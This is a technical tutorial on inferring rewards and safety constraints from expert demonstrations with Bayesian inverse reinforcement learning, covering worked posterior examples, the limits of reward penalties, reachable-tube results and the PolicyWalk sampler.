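# Using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning techniques to infer constraints

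## Inferring rewards and constraints from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL starts from the choices of an expert, such as a skilled driver, and searches for a reward function that would make those choices sensible. Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over reward functions, while other methods return a single one. The distribution can also be used to estimate how badly a policy learned from the expert might perform.

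Experts follow rules as well as pursue goals. A driver who takes a detour may enjoy the scenery, or may know that the direct road is closed. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) addresses the second case. It assumes the driver's goal is known and infers what the driver had to avoid. Inferring constraints has nearly the same mathematical form as inferring rewards, so the Bayesian tools built for rewards are a natural starting point. Some of them work for constraints with small changes and others fail, which matters a good deal when the constraint exists for safety.

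### Markov decision processes, value and feature counts

Both problems model the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of arriving in each state after a given action in the current one. It also has a reward function $R$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the discounted reward it earns on average:

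$$V_R^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

The optimal Q-value, $Q_R^*(s,a)$, is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on.

Suppose an agent can reach a goal by three routes. The short route earns a reward of 10 and passes through cell x. The middle route earns 9 and passes through cell y. The long route earns 8 and passes through neither. These rewards are totals for a whole run, including any discounting. A policy that takes the short and long routes half the time each has a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9.

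Many IRL methods assume that reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state such as distance from the kerb. If $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features and $w$ their weights, then the value of a policy is $w^\top \mu(\pi)$. The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature counts, the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. With one feature marking each route, the weights in the example are (10, 9, 8), and the half-and-half policy has feature counts (0.5, 0, 0.5). Brown and Niekum (2017) point out in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption restricts the reward little, because a feature can itself be a nonlinear function of the state. The assumption also saves computation, because feature counts depend only on the policy and the transition probabilities, so $\mu(\pi)$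 can be calculated once and used to find the policy's value under every candidate reward.

### Hard and soft constraints

A constrained MDP adds a cost function $c$ and a limit $\epsilon$ on cost. There may be several such pairs. A soft constraint limits the expected cumulative cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right] \le \epsilon$$

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes soft constraints as ones that the agent satisfies on average per episode, so single episodes may exceed the limit if others stay far enough below it. The paper contrasts these with the hard constraints that earlier work had focused on.

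A hard constraint allows no exceptions. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) defines it as requiring $c(s_t,a_t) \le 0$ with probability 1 at every time step. One can also treat a hard constraint as an extreme case of a soft one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint hard when $\epsilon$ equals the lowest cost that any path can incur, usually zero, and soft when $\epsilon$ is higher.

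In the three-route example, suppose entering x has a constraint cost of 1. A hard constraint rules out the short route, while a soft constraint with a limit of 0.2 and no discounting lets the agent take it in one run out of five. If the expert never breaks the rules, one observed trip through x proves that there is no hard constraint on x, but the trip is still consistent with a soft constraint. Soft constraints suit environments where chance or sensor noise can make even a careful expert enter a state it is trying to avoid.

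### Bayes' rule for rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the expert's actions as evidence about an unknown reward. Their data are a list $D$ of state-action pairs: the expert was in state $s$ and took action $a$. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise reward, as opposed to exploring, and follows a policy that does not change over time. The probability of the data under a candidate reward $R$ is then a product with one factor for each observed action:

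$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{\alpha Q_R^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\alpha Q_R^*(s,b)}}$$

This is the Boltzmann likelihood. An expert who follows it usually picks good actions and makes small mistakes more often than large ones. The parameter $\alpha$ represents confidence in the expert, and its inverse is the temperature. The expert almost never errs when $\alpha$ is very large and chooses at random when $\alpha$ is zero. With no constraint and a temperature of 1, an expert facing the three routes would take the short one with probability 0.665, the middle one with probability 0.245 and the long one with probability 0.090.

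Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with a prior $P(R)$, the probability that each reward had before anyone saw the expert act:

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

The result is the posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the transition probabilities do not appear in the likelihood because they are the same for every candidate reward and so cancel out.

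The prior encodes outside knowledge about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior over a bounded range when nothing is known about it. If most states probably have negligible reward, a Gaussian or Laplace distribution centred on zero fits better. For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, they propose a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range.

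A distribution over rewards is necessary because behaviour does not determine a unique reward. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Ramachandran and Amir give a less extreme example, a four-state MDP in which the expert keeps returning to one state and sometimes moves from it at random to one of two others. A high reward in any of these three states would explain the policy.

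The Boltzmann likelihood does not determine a unique reward. Adding the same constant to the Q-values of all actions in a state leaves the likelihood unchanged, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator. Doubling every reward while halving $\alpha$ also leaves it unchanged, so we cannot tell from the data whether an expert cares strongly about the rewards or just chooses actions precisely. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the feature weights to sum to 1, but infinitely many rewards can still lead to the same optimal policy. Even with unlimited demonstrations, several rewards can explain the behaviour equally well.

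The denominator $P(D)$ is a sum or integral over every possible reward, which is rarely practical to compute. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing it. At each step, MCMC proposes a small random change to the current candidate reward and accepts or rejects the change according to a ratio of posterior probabilities, in which $P(D)$ cancels. After enough steps, the candidates along the chain behave like samples from the posterior, so averages over them estimate posterior averages.

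### Bayes' rule for constraints

In the constraint version, the reward is given and is called the nominal reward. The unknown is instead the constraint set $C$, the set of states (or state-action pairs) that the expert must avoid. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) likewise contrasts IRL, which recovers the reward behind unconstrained behaviour, with constraint learning, which recovers the constraint that an expert satisfies while maximising a known reward.

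Fixing the reward is a strong assumption, but it makes the constraints easier to identify. Without it, as Liu and colleagues note, many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) describes two ways to obtain a nominal reward. The first is to use a generic task description, such as reaching the goal in the least time. A generic model of a car might include speeds up to 500 km/h, and inference from actual driving would then reveal the speed limit. The second is to learn the reward by ordinary IRL at a time when the system was well understood, and treat later changes in behaviour as evidence of a new constraint.

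Adding a state-action pair to the hard constraint set $C$ of an MDP removes that action from that state. If a state has no permitted actions left, then in a deterministic MDP any action that leads there is also forbidden. The same rule applies backwards through earlier states until no more actions are removed. In the three-route example, putting x in $C$ removes the short route as an option at the start.

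For the likelihood, Scobee and Sastry use the maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues (2008), from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It assigns a probability to a whole trajectory $\xi$ (a complete path of states and actions) in proportion to the exponential of its total reward. With a temperature of 1, the constrained version is:

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \text{ if } \xi \text{ avoids } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

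Here $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\xi')}$ over all trajectories $\xi'$ that avoid $C$. The likelihoods of independent demonstrations multiply, and Bayes' rule gives $P(C \mid D) \propto P(D \mid C)\,P(C)$, as it did for rewards.

The constraint set affects this formula only by deciding whether the demonstration is possible at all and by determining $Z(C)$. Forbidding more trajectories shrinks $Z(C)$ and leaves the numerator unchanged, so a larger constraint set never makes the demonstrations less likely, provided it allows the paths that the expert took. Scobee and Sastry conclude that if every possible constraint set is a candidate, the one with the highest likelihood forbids everything that the expert did not do. Evidence that a cell is safe comes from an expert walking through it, or from the prior.

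This likelihood scores whole trajectories, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's scores single actions and assumes optimal behaviour afterwards. The two can give different values when a trajectory involves several choices. They agree in the three-route example because the agent makes only one choice. The trajectory likelihood is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. For stochastic environments, later work uses a version that scores each action given only what the agent knows at the time.

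### The posterior in the three-route example

The expert takes the long route once. The constraint is hard, the temperature is 1, and the four possible constraint sets (nothing, x alone, y alone, or both) each have a prior probability of 0.25.

The three routes have exponentiated rewards of $e^{10}$, $e^9$ and $e^8$. Dividing all of them by $e^8$ leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives simpler numbers: 7.389 for the short route, 2.718 for the middle route and 1 for the long route. The likelihood of the demonstration under each constraint set is 1 divided by the sum over the routes that remain open:

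- nothing forbidden: 1 / (7.389 + 2.718 + 1) = 1 / 11.107 = 0.090
- x forbidden: 1 / (2.718 + 1) = 1 / 3.718 = 0.269
- y forbidden: 1 / (7.389 + 1) = 1 / 8.389 = 0.119
- both forbidden: 1 / 1 = 1

Multiplying each likelihood by 0.25 and dividing by the total, 0.370, gives the posterior.

| Constraint set | Open routes | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | short, middle, long | 0.090 | 0.023 | 0.061 |
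| x | middle, long | 0.269 | 0.067 | 0.182 |
| y | short, long | 0.119 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| x and y | long | 1 | 0.250 | 0.677 |

Adding the unrounded probabilities of the two sets that contain x (about 0.182 and 0.677) gives a probability of 0.858 that x is forbidden. The same calculation for y (about 0.081 and 0.677) gives 0.757. Both probabilities started at 0.5. The one for x rises further because the expert gave up more reward by avoiding x. If the short route were open, taking a reward of 8 instead of 10 would be a large mistake, while taking 8 instead of 9 could easily be a slip.

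If the expert had taken the middle route instead, both sets containing y would have a likelihood of zero. The posterior probability would be 0.749 that only x is forbidden and 0.251 that nothing is.

The numbers also depend on the model of the expert. At a temperature of 0.5, which describes a more careful expert, the original demonstration gives 0.971 for x and 0.883 for y. An expert who chooses at random among the open routes still gives 0.643 for each. Random behaviour reveals no preferences, but a random expert is more likely to take the long route when fewer alternatives are open, so the likelihood is higher under hypotheses that close more of the alternatives.

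The prior has a larger effect. Suppose each cell independently has a 10% chance of being forbidden, instead of the 50% implied by the uniform prior. The posterior probability of being forbidden is then 0.290 for x and 0.176 for y, and the most probable set of forbidden cells is the empty set, at 0.619. One demonstration is not enough to outweigh a confident prior, and the 0.858 obtained under the uniform prior depends on that prior as well as the data.

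Demonstrations provide almost no information about places the expert had no reason to visit. If we add a fourth route, worth only 2, that passes through a cell z, and return to the uniform prior, the expert's choice of the long route raises the probability that z is forbidden only from 0.5 to about 0.5005. The change is small because the expert would almost never take such a poor route, even if z were allowed.

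Listing every possible constraint set is practical for two cells, but a 9-by-9 grid has 81 cells and more than 10²⁴ possible sets, so larger problems need sampling.

### A short history

IRL has roots in control theory, where Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 which objectives a given control law would optimise. Stuart Russell posed the question for reinforcement learning in 1998. Early algorithms returned a single reward. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir introduced a posterior over rewards and an MCMC sampler for it called PolicyWalk. In tests on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less value.

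*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still used the sampler in one of its experiments, eighteen years after it was introduced. The sampler scales poorly because MCMC becomes slow as the number of unknowns grows. In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues kept the Boltzmann likelihood but replaced sampling with variational inference, which uses optimisation to fit a tractable distribution to the posterior. Theirs was the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels, and they tested it on two Atari games.

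Constraint inference also began with single estimates. Glen Chou and colleagues (2018) generated paths that would have earned more than the expert's, and reasoned that something on those paths must be forbidden. This left many candidate constraints with no principled way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry ranked them in 2019 using the likelihood above. Their algorithm adds one constraint at a time, always the one that removes the most probable of the remaining undemonstrated behaviour. It stops when another constraint would barely improve the match with the data, so that it does not forbid everything the expert did not do.

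Scobee and Sastry tested their algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations. The constraints it selected were real, but it missed a forbidden diagonal move because the expert would hardly ever have wanted to make it. The data give no information about cell z for the same reason. They also applied the algorithm to recorded paths of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor. It found the obstacle in the middle of the room, but missed some of its cells and marked three cells that were not part of it. Scobee and Sastry used Bayes' rule with a uniform prior only to justify choosing the constraint set with the highest likelihood. In the three-route example, that set forbids both x and y, and the method does not report the 0.323 probability that at least one of them is open.

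Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar introduced BICRL, a method that infers a posterior over constraints, in the 2021 workshop paper *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The journal version is *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022). BICRL samples constraint sets jointly with a penalty weight, the amount of reward subtracted at each violation. It can learn from partial trajectories and imperfect experts, and it works in environments with random outcomes. In their experiments, it inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and led to safer policies. Liu and colleagues note that its main limitation is that it works with discrete states, and that extending it to continuous ones remained an open problem in 2024.

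Later methods handle continuous states by approximating the posterior. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that previous Bayesian methods of this kind fit a convenient family of distributions and return only the mean constraint. Its method lets the user choose a confidence level and aims to infer a constraint that is, with the chosen confidence, at least as strict as the true one.

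Much recent work addresses a different problem, that many ICRL methods learn by trial and error and may violate the unknown constraint while doing so. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed learning a model of the environment from safe demonstrations alone, using it to simulate nearby paths that would have earned more reward, and treating those paths as evidence of what the expert had to avoid. They return to the reasoning in the 2018 work of Chou, who is a co-author. The method outperformed existing offline methods on simulated robot tasks, but it trains a single neural network to represent the constraint and gives no posterior.

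## Replacing a constraint with a reward penalty

The quickest way to apply reward-inference tools to constraints is to write the constraint as a negative reward. Let $R$ be the nominal reward and $C$ the constraint set. Subtracting a penalty weight $w$ at every visit to $C$ gives

$$R_w(s) = R(s) - w\,\mathbf{1}[s \in C]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[s \in C]$ equals 1 inside the constraint set and 0 outside it. The indicator acts as one more feature, with weight $-w$, so a policy's value is still a weighted sum of feature counts. The Boltzmann likelihood and the MCMC samplers then work without modification. However, an agent that obeys a constraint and an agent that pays a penalty can behave identically in one task and differently in the next.

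### The Lagrangian of a soft constraint

Write $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ for the expected discounted reward and cost of a policy $\pi$, and $\epsilon$ for the limit that a soft constraint sets on the cost. The Lagrangian combines the goal and the limit in one expression, using a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^\pi - \lambda\,(V_c^\pi - \epsilon) = V_{r-\lambda c}^\pi + \lambda\epsilon$$

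The second equality holds because a policy's value is linear in the reward. The term $\lambda\epsilon$ is the same for every policy, so for a fixed $\lambda$, maximising the Lagrangian is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. If each violation has a cost of 1, the multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty weight.

For any $\lambda$, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best value the constraint permits, because the second term never lowers the value of a policy within the limit. Minimizing this maximum over $\lambda$ makes the two equal, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes this result from a 2019 theorem by Santiago Paternain and colleagues. A hard constraint with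 a limit of zero fails the last condition, because no policy has a negative cost. In a finite MDP, linear programming still guarantees that some finite penalty is large enough.

The right multiplier depends on the rewards as well as the constraint, so it can change even when the constraint stays the same. In the three-route example, suppose that only x carries a cost and the limit is 0.2. The best policy takes the short route in one run out of five and the middle route otherwise, for a value of 9.2. The multiplier is 1, the extra reward per unit of cost (10 − 9). If roadworks cut the middle route's reward to 5, the best alternative becomes the long route at 8, and the multiplier rises to 2. If the short route's reward falls below 9 instead, the agent has no reason to enter x and the multiplier is 0.

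### Experts who take risks on purpose

Even the correct multiplier does not fully replace a soft constraint. For example, an agent might face a single choice between a risky action, with a reward and cost of 1, and a safe action, with a reward and cost of 0. If the budget for expected cost is 0.3, the best policy takes the risky action 30% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.3.

With a penalty weight of $w$, the risky action is worth $1 - w$. An optimal agent always takes it if $w$ is below 1 and never takes it if $w$ is above 1. At $w = 1$, the correct multiplier, the two actions are worth the same, so every mixture of them is optimal, including always taking the risky one.

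A Boltzmann model can match the observed 30%, but only by treating the risky choices as noise. The model's probability of the risky action is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha(1-w)})$, which equals 0.3 when $\alpha(1-w) = -0.847$. At a temperature of 1, this gives a penalty of 1.847. The fitted model describes an expert who prefers the safe action and takes the risky one by mistake 30% of the time, but the actual expert deliberately took the risky action as often as the budget allowed.

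An agent that maximises the fitted reward never takes the risky action, so it earns 0 instead of 0.3. If the reward for the risky action rises to 2, a constrained expert still takes it 30% of the time, but the fitted model predicts 54%. At a temperature of 0.1, the same data imply a penalty of 1.085, and the model predicts 99.99% when the reward is 2.

### Moving a penalty to a new task

Penalties are also a problem when the constraint is hard and the expert is careful. Liu and colleagues give an example with two paths to a goal. The shortest path earns a reward of 10 but passes through a state $s^c$, while the second shortest earns 9 and avoids it. The expert always takes the second path. This could be because $s^c$ is forbidden, or because visiting it carries a penalty of $1 + \eta$, for some small positive $\eta$, which makes the shortest path worth $9 - \eta$. Both explanations reproduce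 the expert's behaviour perfectly.

In a new task, the shortest path still earns 10 but the second path earns only $9 - 2\eta$. An agent that has learned the constraint still avoids $s^c$, but one that has learned the penalty values the shortest path at $9 - \eta$ and therefore goes through $s^c$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the penalty is 1.1 and the two paths are worth 8.9 and 8.8. The permitted path is worth only 0.2 less than before, yet the agent now enters a state that the expert never entered.

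Yue and colleagues describe a similar failure on a 2-by-5 grid with a discount factor of 0.7. The goal is worth 10, and a forbidden cell lies on the direct path to it. A penalty of 3 on that cell makes the direct move worth 1.9 and the detour 2.401, so the agent takes the detour, as the expert does. In the new task, the goal is worth 20 and moves sometimes have unintended results. The direct move is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.046, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. The larger goal reward alone would cause this, because it raises the smallest penalty that keeps the agent out of the cell from about 2.5 to about 5.

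### Demonstrations do not determine the size of the penalty

A penalty of 100 would have survived all these changes, so it matters whether demonstrations can distinguish a small penalty from a large one. They cannot do so if the expert never breaks the rule. In the three-route example, the expert takes the long route once at a temperature of 1. If both x and y carry the penalty, the likelihood is

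$$P(\text{long} \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + (7.389 + 2.718)\,e^{-w}}$$

If only one cell carries the penalty, the factor $e^{-w}$ applies only to the route through that cell.

| Penalty weight | Penalty on x only | Penalty on y only | Penalty on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.212 | 0.114 | 0.422 |
| 5 | 0.265 | 0.119 | 0.936 |
| 10 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.9995 |
| No limit | 0.269 | 0.119 | 1 |

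Each column rises and then levels off at the likelihood of the corresponding hard constraint. Once the penalty exceeds about 10, increasing it further barely changes the expert's behaviour.

Because of this flat tail, multiplying the likelihood by a flat prior over all positive penalties gives an infinite integral, so no proper posterior exists. Capping the prior gives a proper posterior, but the cap then largely determines the answer. With the penalty on both cells, the posterior median is 11.2 if the cap is 20 and 51.2 if the cap is 100. A bound on policy loss that counts each violation as a loss of $w$ depends on the cap in the same way.

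More demonstrations of the same kind rule out small penalties, but the likelihood stays nearly flat across large ones. After 100 trips along the long route, a penalty of 5 has a likelihood of 0.001, a penalty of 10 has a likelihood of 0.955, and larger penalties have likelihoods even closer to 1. Rankings that always place safe paths above unsafe ones also leave the likelihood nearly flat at large penalties. Demonstrations can set an upper limit on the penalty only if the expert sometimes breaks the rule, so a safer expert's demonstrations give less information about how large the penalty should be. If the expert takes the short route on one trip in ten and the long route on the rest, the likelihood peaks at a penalty of 4.5 and falls towards zero beyond it.

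Reward inference avoids an unbounded prior by fixing the scale of the weights, for example by giving the weight vector length one. A flat prior on the resulting bounded set is proper. With constraints, the nominal reward has already fixed the scale. The penalty is in the same units as the three routes' rewards of 10, 9 and 8, and its size relative to the differences between them determines which route the agent takes.

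Rescaling the nominal reward and the penalty together to length one would lose this information. In the three-route example with a temperature of 1, the likelihood would be highest for an expert who ignores the nominal reward. Even that expert would break the rule 42% of the time, because the rescaling limits the penalty to 1.

### Evidence for plain reward inference

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued in 2024 that constraint inference does not need a separate multiplier. They start from a general form of ICRL in which a cost, a multiplier and a learner's policy are all unknown:

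$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\left(V_{r-\lambda c}^{\pi_E} - V_{r-\lambda c}^{\pi}\right)$$

The bracket is the margin by which the expert's policy $\pi_E$ beats the learner's. The cost and the multiplier appear only as the product $\lambda c$. If multiplying any candidate cost by a non-negative number gives another candidate, searching over $c$ alone reaches every such product, so the multiplier is redundant and the problem reduces to ordinary IRL with the reward $r - c$. Many earlier methods represented the constraint with a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1. Scaling can take that output outside this range, so the argument does not apply to those methods.

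Hugessen and colleagues tested the simplification on five simulated robots from an existing benchmark, including a running "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The constraints mostly restrict where a robot may go along one axis. They trained each method for 5 million steps with five random seeds, then measured the share of episodes with any violation and the reward a robot collected before its first violation. They mainly compared the simplification with MECL, a maximum entropy constraint method that uses a multiplier.

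The basic version of IRL had a significantly lower violation rate than MECL on three of four summary statistics, and its rewards were generally higher, though not always significantly. An improved version had significantly higher rewards than MECL on all four statistics and a significantly lower violation rate on three. Most of the improvement came from pushing the learned cost towards zero on states that the expert visited. On half-cheetah data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained violations, both methods kept violations close to zero. The improved version got higher rewards, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

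These results show that reward inference is competitive, but they do not isolate the effect of removing the multiplier. The methods being compared used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and when Hugessen and colleagues tried a multiplier method with their own algorithm, it performed poorly. Results also varied widely between seeds. Penalty size is still a design choice. The basic version clips the learned cost to between 0 and 20, a cap chosen by hand, while the improved version lets the cost grow freely on states the expert never visited. Most importantly, the robots were tested on the tasks they had trained on, where a penalty and a constraint can produce the same behaviour.

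### Evidence from changed tasks

Yue and colleagues took up the comparison in 2025 and added new tasks. They call the penalty approach inverse reward correction, and their theory confirms that it is easier to learn. Their guarantee for constraint inference requires $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as many samples to reach a given accuracy as their guarantee for reward correction. That is about 11 times as many when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.7, and 10,000 times as many when it is 0.99. Both guarantees are upper limits on the number of samples needed, so the gap in practice may be smaller.

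Constraint inference uses the extra samples to estimate which actions would have earned more reward than the expert's. As in Chou and colleagues' 2018 work, the constraint must forbid those actions. Reward correction skips this estimate and looks for any change to the reward that makes the expert's policy optimal.

The experiments used four grids of 7 by 7 cells. In the original tasks, the goal was worth 1 and 5% of moves were random. In the new tasks, the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four grids, and 10% of moves were random. Reward correction learned faster in the original tasks, but its penalties did not prevent violations in the new ones. The learned costs kept violations near zero and let the agent earn about as much as the expert. Raising the goal reward up to fifteenfold with a fixed penalty is a harsh test, but smaller changes also caused failures. In a version of the first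 grid with a soft constraint, the penalty remained safe up to a goal reward of 1.4 and failed at 1.6. On the simulated half-cheetah, penalties failed after a 10% increase in rewards and some added sensor noise.

The theoretical guarantee for learned constraints covers only hard constraints, and only state-action pairs that would have been tempting in both the original task and the new one. In the three-route example, it would not cover cell z, whose route was worth only 2, even if a new task made that route the best.

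Learned costs can also fail with soft constraints. In one of Yue and colleagues' examples, a cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8, leaving out a discount factor that applies equally to both. A learned cost of 0.85 explains why the expert avoids the cell, since it also exceeds the budget. In a new environment, the same action reaches the cell only 90% of the time. The learned expected cost is then 0.765, which is within the budget, but the true expected cost is 0.9, which is not. The demonstrations did not determine the size of the cost, just as they do not determine the size of a penalty. The theory for soft constraints also assumes that the expert's policy is deterministic, which excludes experts who use their budget by taking a risk 30% of the time.

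### Turning a penalty back into a constraint

If the nominal reward is known, subtracting it from the learned reward leaves the penalty. Hugessen and colleagues point out that this penalty can serve as the cost function of a constrained problem, in which one solves for the multiplier again for each new task. Liu and colleagues are more cautious, noting that separating the original cost from its multiplier requires the optimal multiplier, and that finding it is equivalent to solving the original constrained problem. This objection matters for soft constraints, where the size of the cost has to match the budget, but a hard constraint only requires knowing where the cost is positive.

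In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) split a learned reward into a task reward and a remainder, which they treat as a cost. They set the cost limit to the highest cost found anywhere in the demonstrations, and solve for a new multiplier in each new task.

In Liu and colleagues' two-path example, the expert's path has no cost, so the limit is zero. The multiplier then rises until the agent leaves $s^c$, even though the learned penalty was only 1.1. Doubling the penalty to 2.2 would lower the shortest path's reward to 7.8, below the permitted path's 8.8. On simulated tray-carrying, wiping and wall-following tasks, the method achieved success rates up to 72% higher than the next best method in new scenarios. However, the agent will avoid a safe state that the expert never visited if the state's learned cost is above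 the limit.

Jang and colleagues assume that they know which features the task reward depends on, but not the reward itself. Learning rewards and constraints together makes it harder to tell a dislike from a prohibition. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, studied this on a small grid with two kinds of expert, one that prefers grass and one that prefers rocks, neither of which may enter water. From 20 unlabelled demonstrations, their method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also gave water a negative reward for both experts. Either the constraint or the negative reward would help to explain why the experts stayed out. The method uses a stopping threshold like Scobee and Sastry's, and if the threshold is too low, it marks cells that the experts merely disliked as forbidden.

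The method also marked some safe cells that no expert had visited. Its mean squared error on a 5-by-5 grid was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single known reward. Separating the two kinds of expert seems to explain little of this improvement, since in a further test with 50 repetitions the error was 0.023 with two expert types and 0.027 with one.

### Inferred constraints depend on the dynamics

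Learning a forbidden set avoids the problem of penalty size, but the set may not be the one the expert had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the failure set, where something has already gone wrong, from the states where failure has become inevitable. A car heading for a tree too fast to stop or turn has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Control theorists call these states, together with the failure set, the backward reachable tube.

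Demonstrations from a safe expert cannot distinguish the failure set from the tube that contains it. A policy that never fails must stay out of the tube, because entering it leads to failure, and a policy that stays out of the tube also avoids the failure set. The two constraints therefore have the same optimal policies. In a deterministic MDP, forbidding any action that leads to a state with no permitted actions has the same effect.

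Qadri and colleagues also prove that an idealised inference method recovers the whole tube. The method compares how often an unconstrained learner and the expert visit each state, and assigns a high cost where the learner goes and the expert does not. The expert never visits the tube, so the cost there is infinite. The proof assumes that the expert visits every state outside the tube, but real demonstrations rarely cover all of those states.

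To test the result, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car driving around a circular obstacle. An agile version could change its speed and turn about twice as sharply as a less agile one. They collected about 200 demonstrations for each version and computed the true tubes separately with a numerical solver. The learned constraints resembled the tubes. The less agile car had the larger tube, and the agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. They suggest that the difference between tube and obstacle has been easy to overlook because researchers commonly test constraint inference on agile systems.

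A constraint learned from a clumsy system is too strict for an agile one. It forbids states from which the agile system could easily escape, and it may leave no permitted path. A constraint learned from a moderately agile system is also too strict for a clumsier one, because the clumsier system adds its own safety margin to the one already in the constraint. Constraints learned from a system agile enough to escape any danger transfer well, since its tube is just the failure set. If the inference is exact, all these errors make the agent too cautious rather than unsafe, because every tube contains the failure set. Penalties, by contrast, failed by letting the agent into forbidden states.

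As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several systems and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. When the tubes are nested, as they are for cars that differ only in agility, this leaves the tube of the most agile car. That car therefore limits how close the estimate can get to the true failure set.

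## Sampling constraint sets with a method built for rewards

A Bayesian method has to sample from a distribution over possible sets, whether the expert was avoiding a failure set or the tube around it. The obvious starting point is PolicyWalk, the sampler Ramachandran and Amir designed for rewards. It works on constraint sets after small changes, but the proof that it is fast no longer applies, and neither does a more recent method for speeding it up.

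### The PolicyWalk sampler

PolicyWalk gives every state its own reward, so an MDP with $N$ states has $N$ unknown numbers. It restricts them to a grid with spacing $\delta$ and proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a random reward vector $R$ on the grid and find its optimal policy $\pi$ by policy iteration, a standard exact method for solving an MDP.
2. Propose a neighbouring vector $\tilde R$, one grid step away from $R$.
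3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy $\pi$ under $\tilde R$.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one $\pi$ chooses, $\pi$ is no longer optimal. Run policy iteration again, starting from $\pi$.
5. Move to $\tilde R$ with probability $\min\{1, P(\tilde R \mid D)/P(R \mid D)\}$, and otherwise stay at $R$. Return to step 2.

Solving the MDP from scratch for every proposal would be slow, and steps 3 and 4 avoid this. For a fixed policy, values are linear in the reward:

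$$V^\pi = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R$$

where $T^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$. Updating the values for a new reward therefore takes only simple arithmetic. When the optimal policy does change, the new one usually resembles the old one, and a few rounds of policy iteration are enough to find it. If reward is linear in features, the chain can move through the feature weights instead.

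To check their method, Ramachandran and Amir sampled rewards for a 16-state MDP and compared them with the rewards that had led an expert to produce the same trajectory. The two distributions were very close.

### When the sampler is provably fast

A Markov chain has mixed once its samples no longer depend on where it started. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior, PolicyWalk mixes to within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2 \log 1/\varepsilon)$ steps if the largest allowed reward $R_{\max}$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

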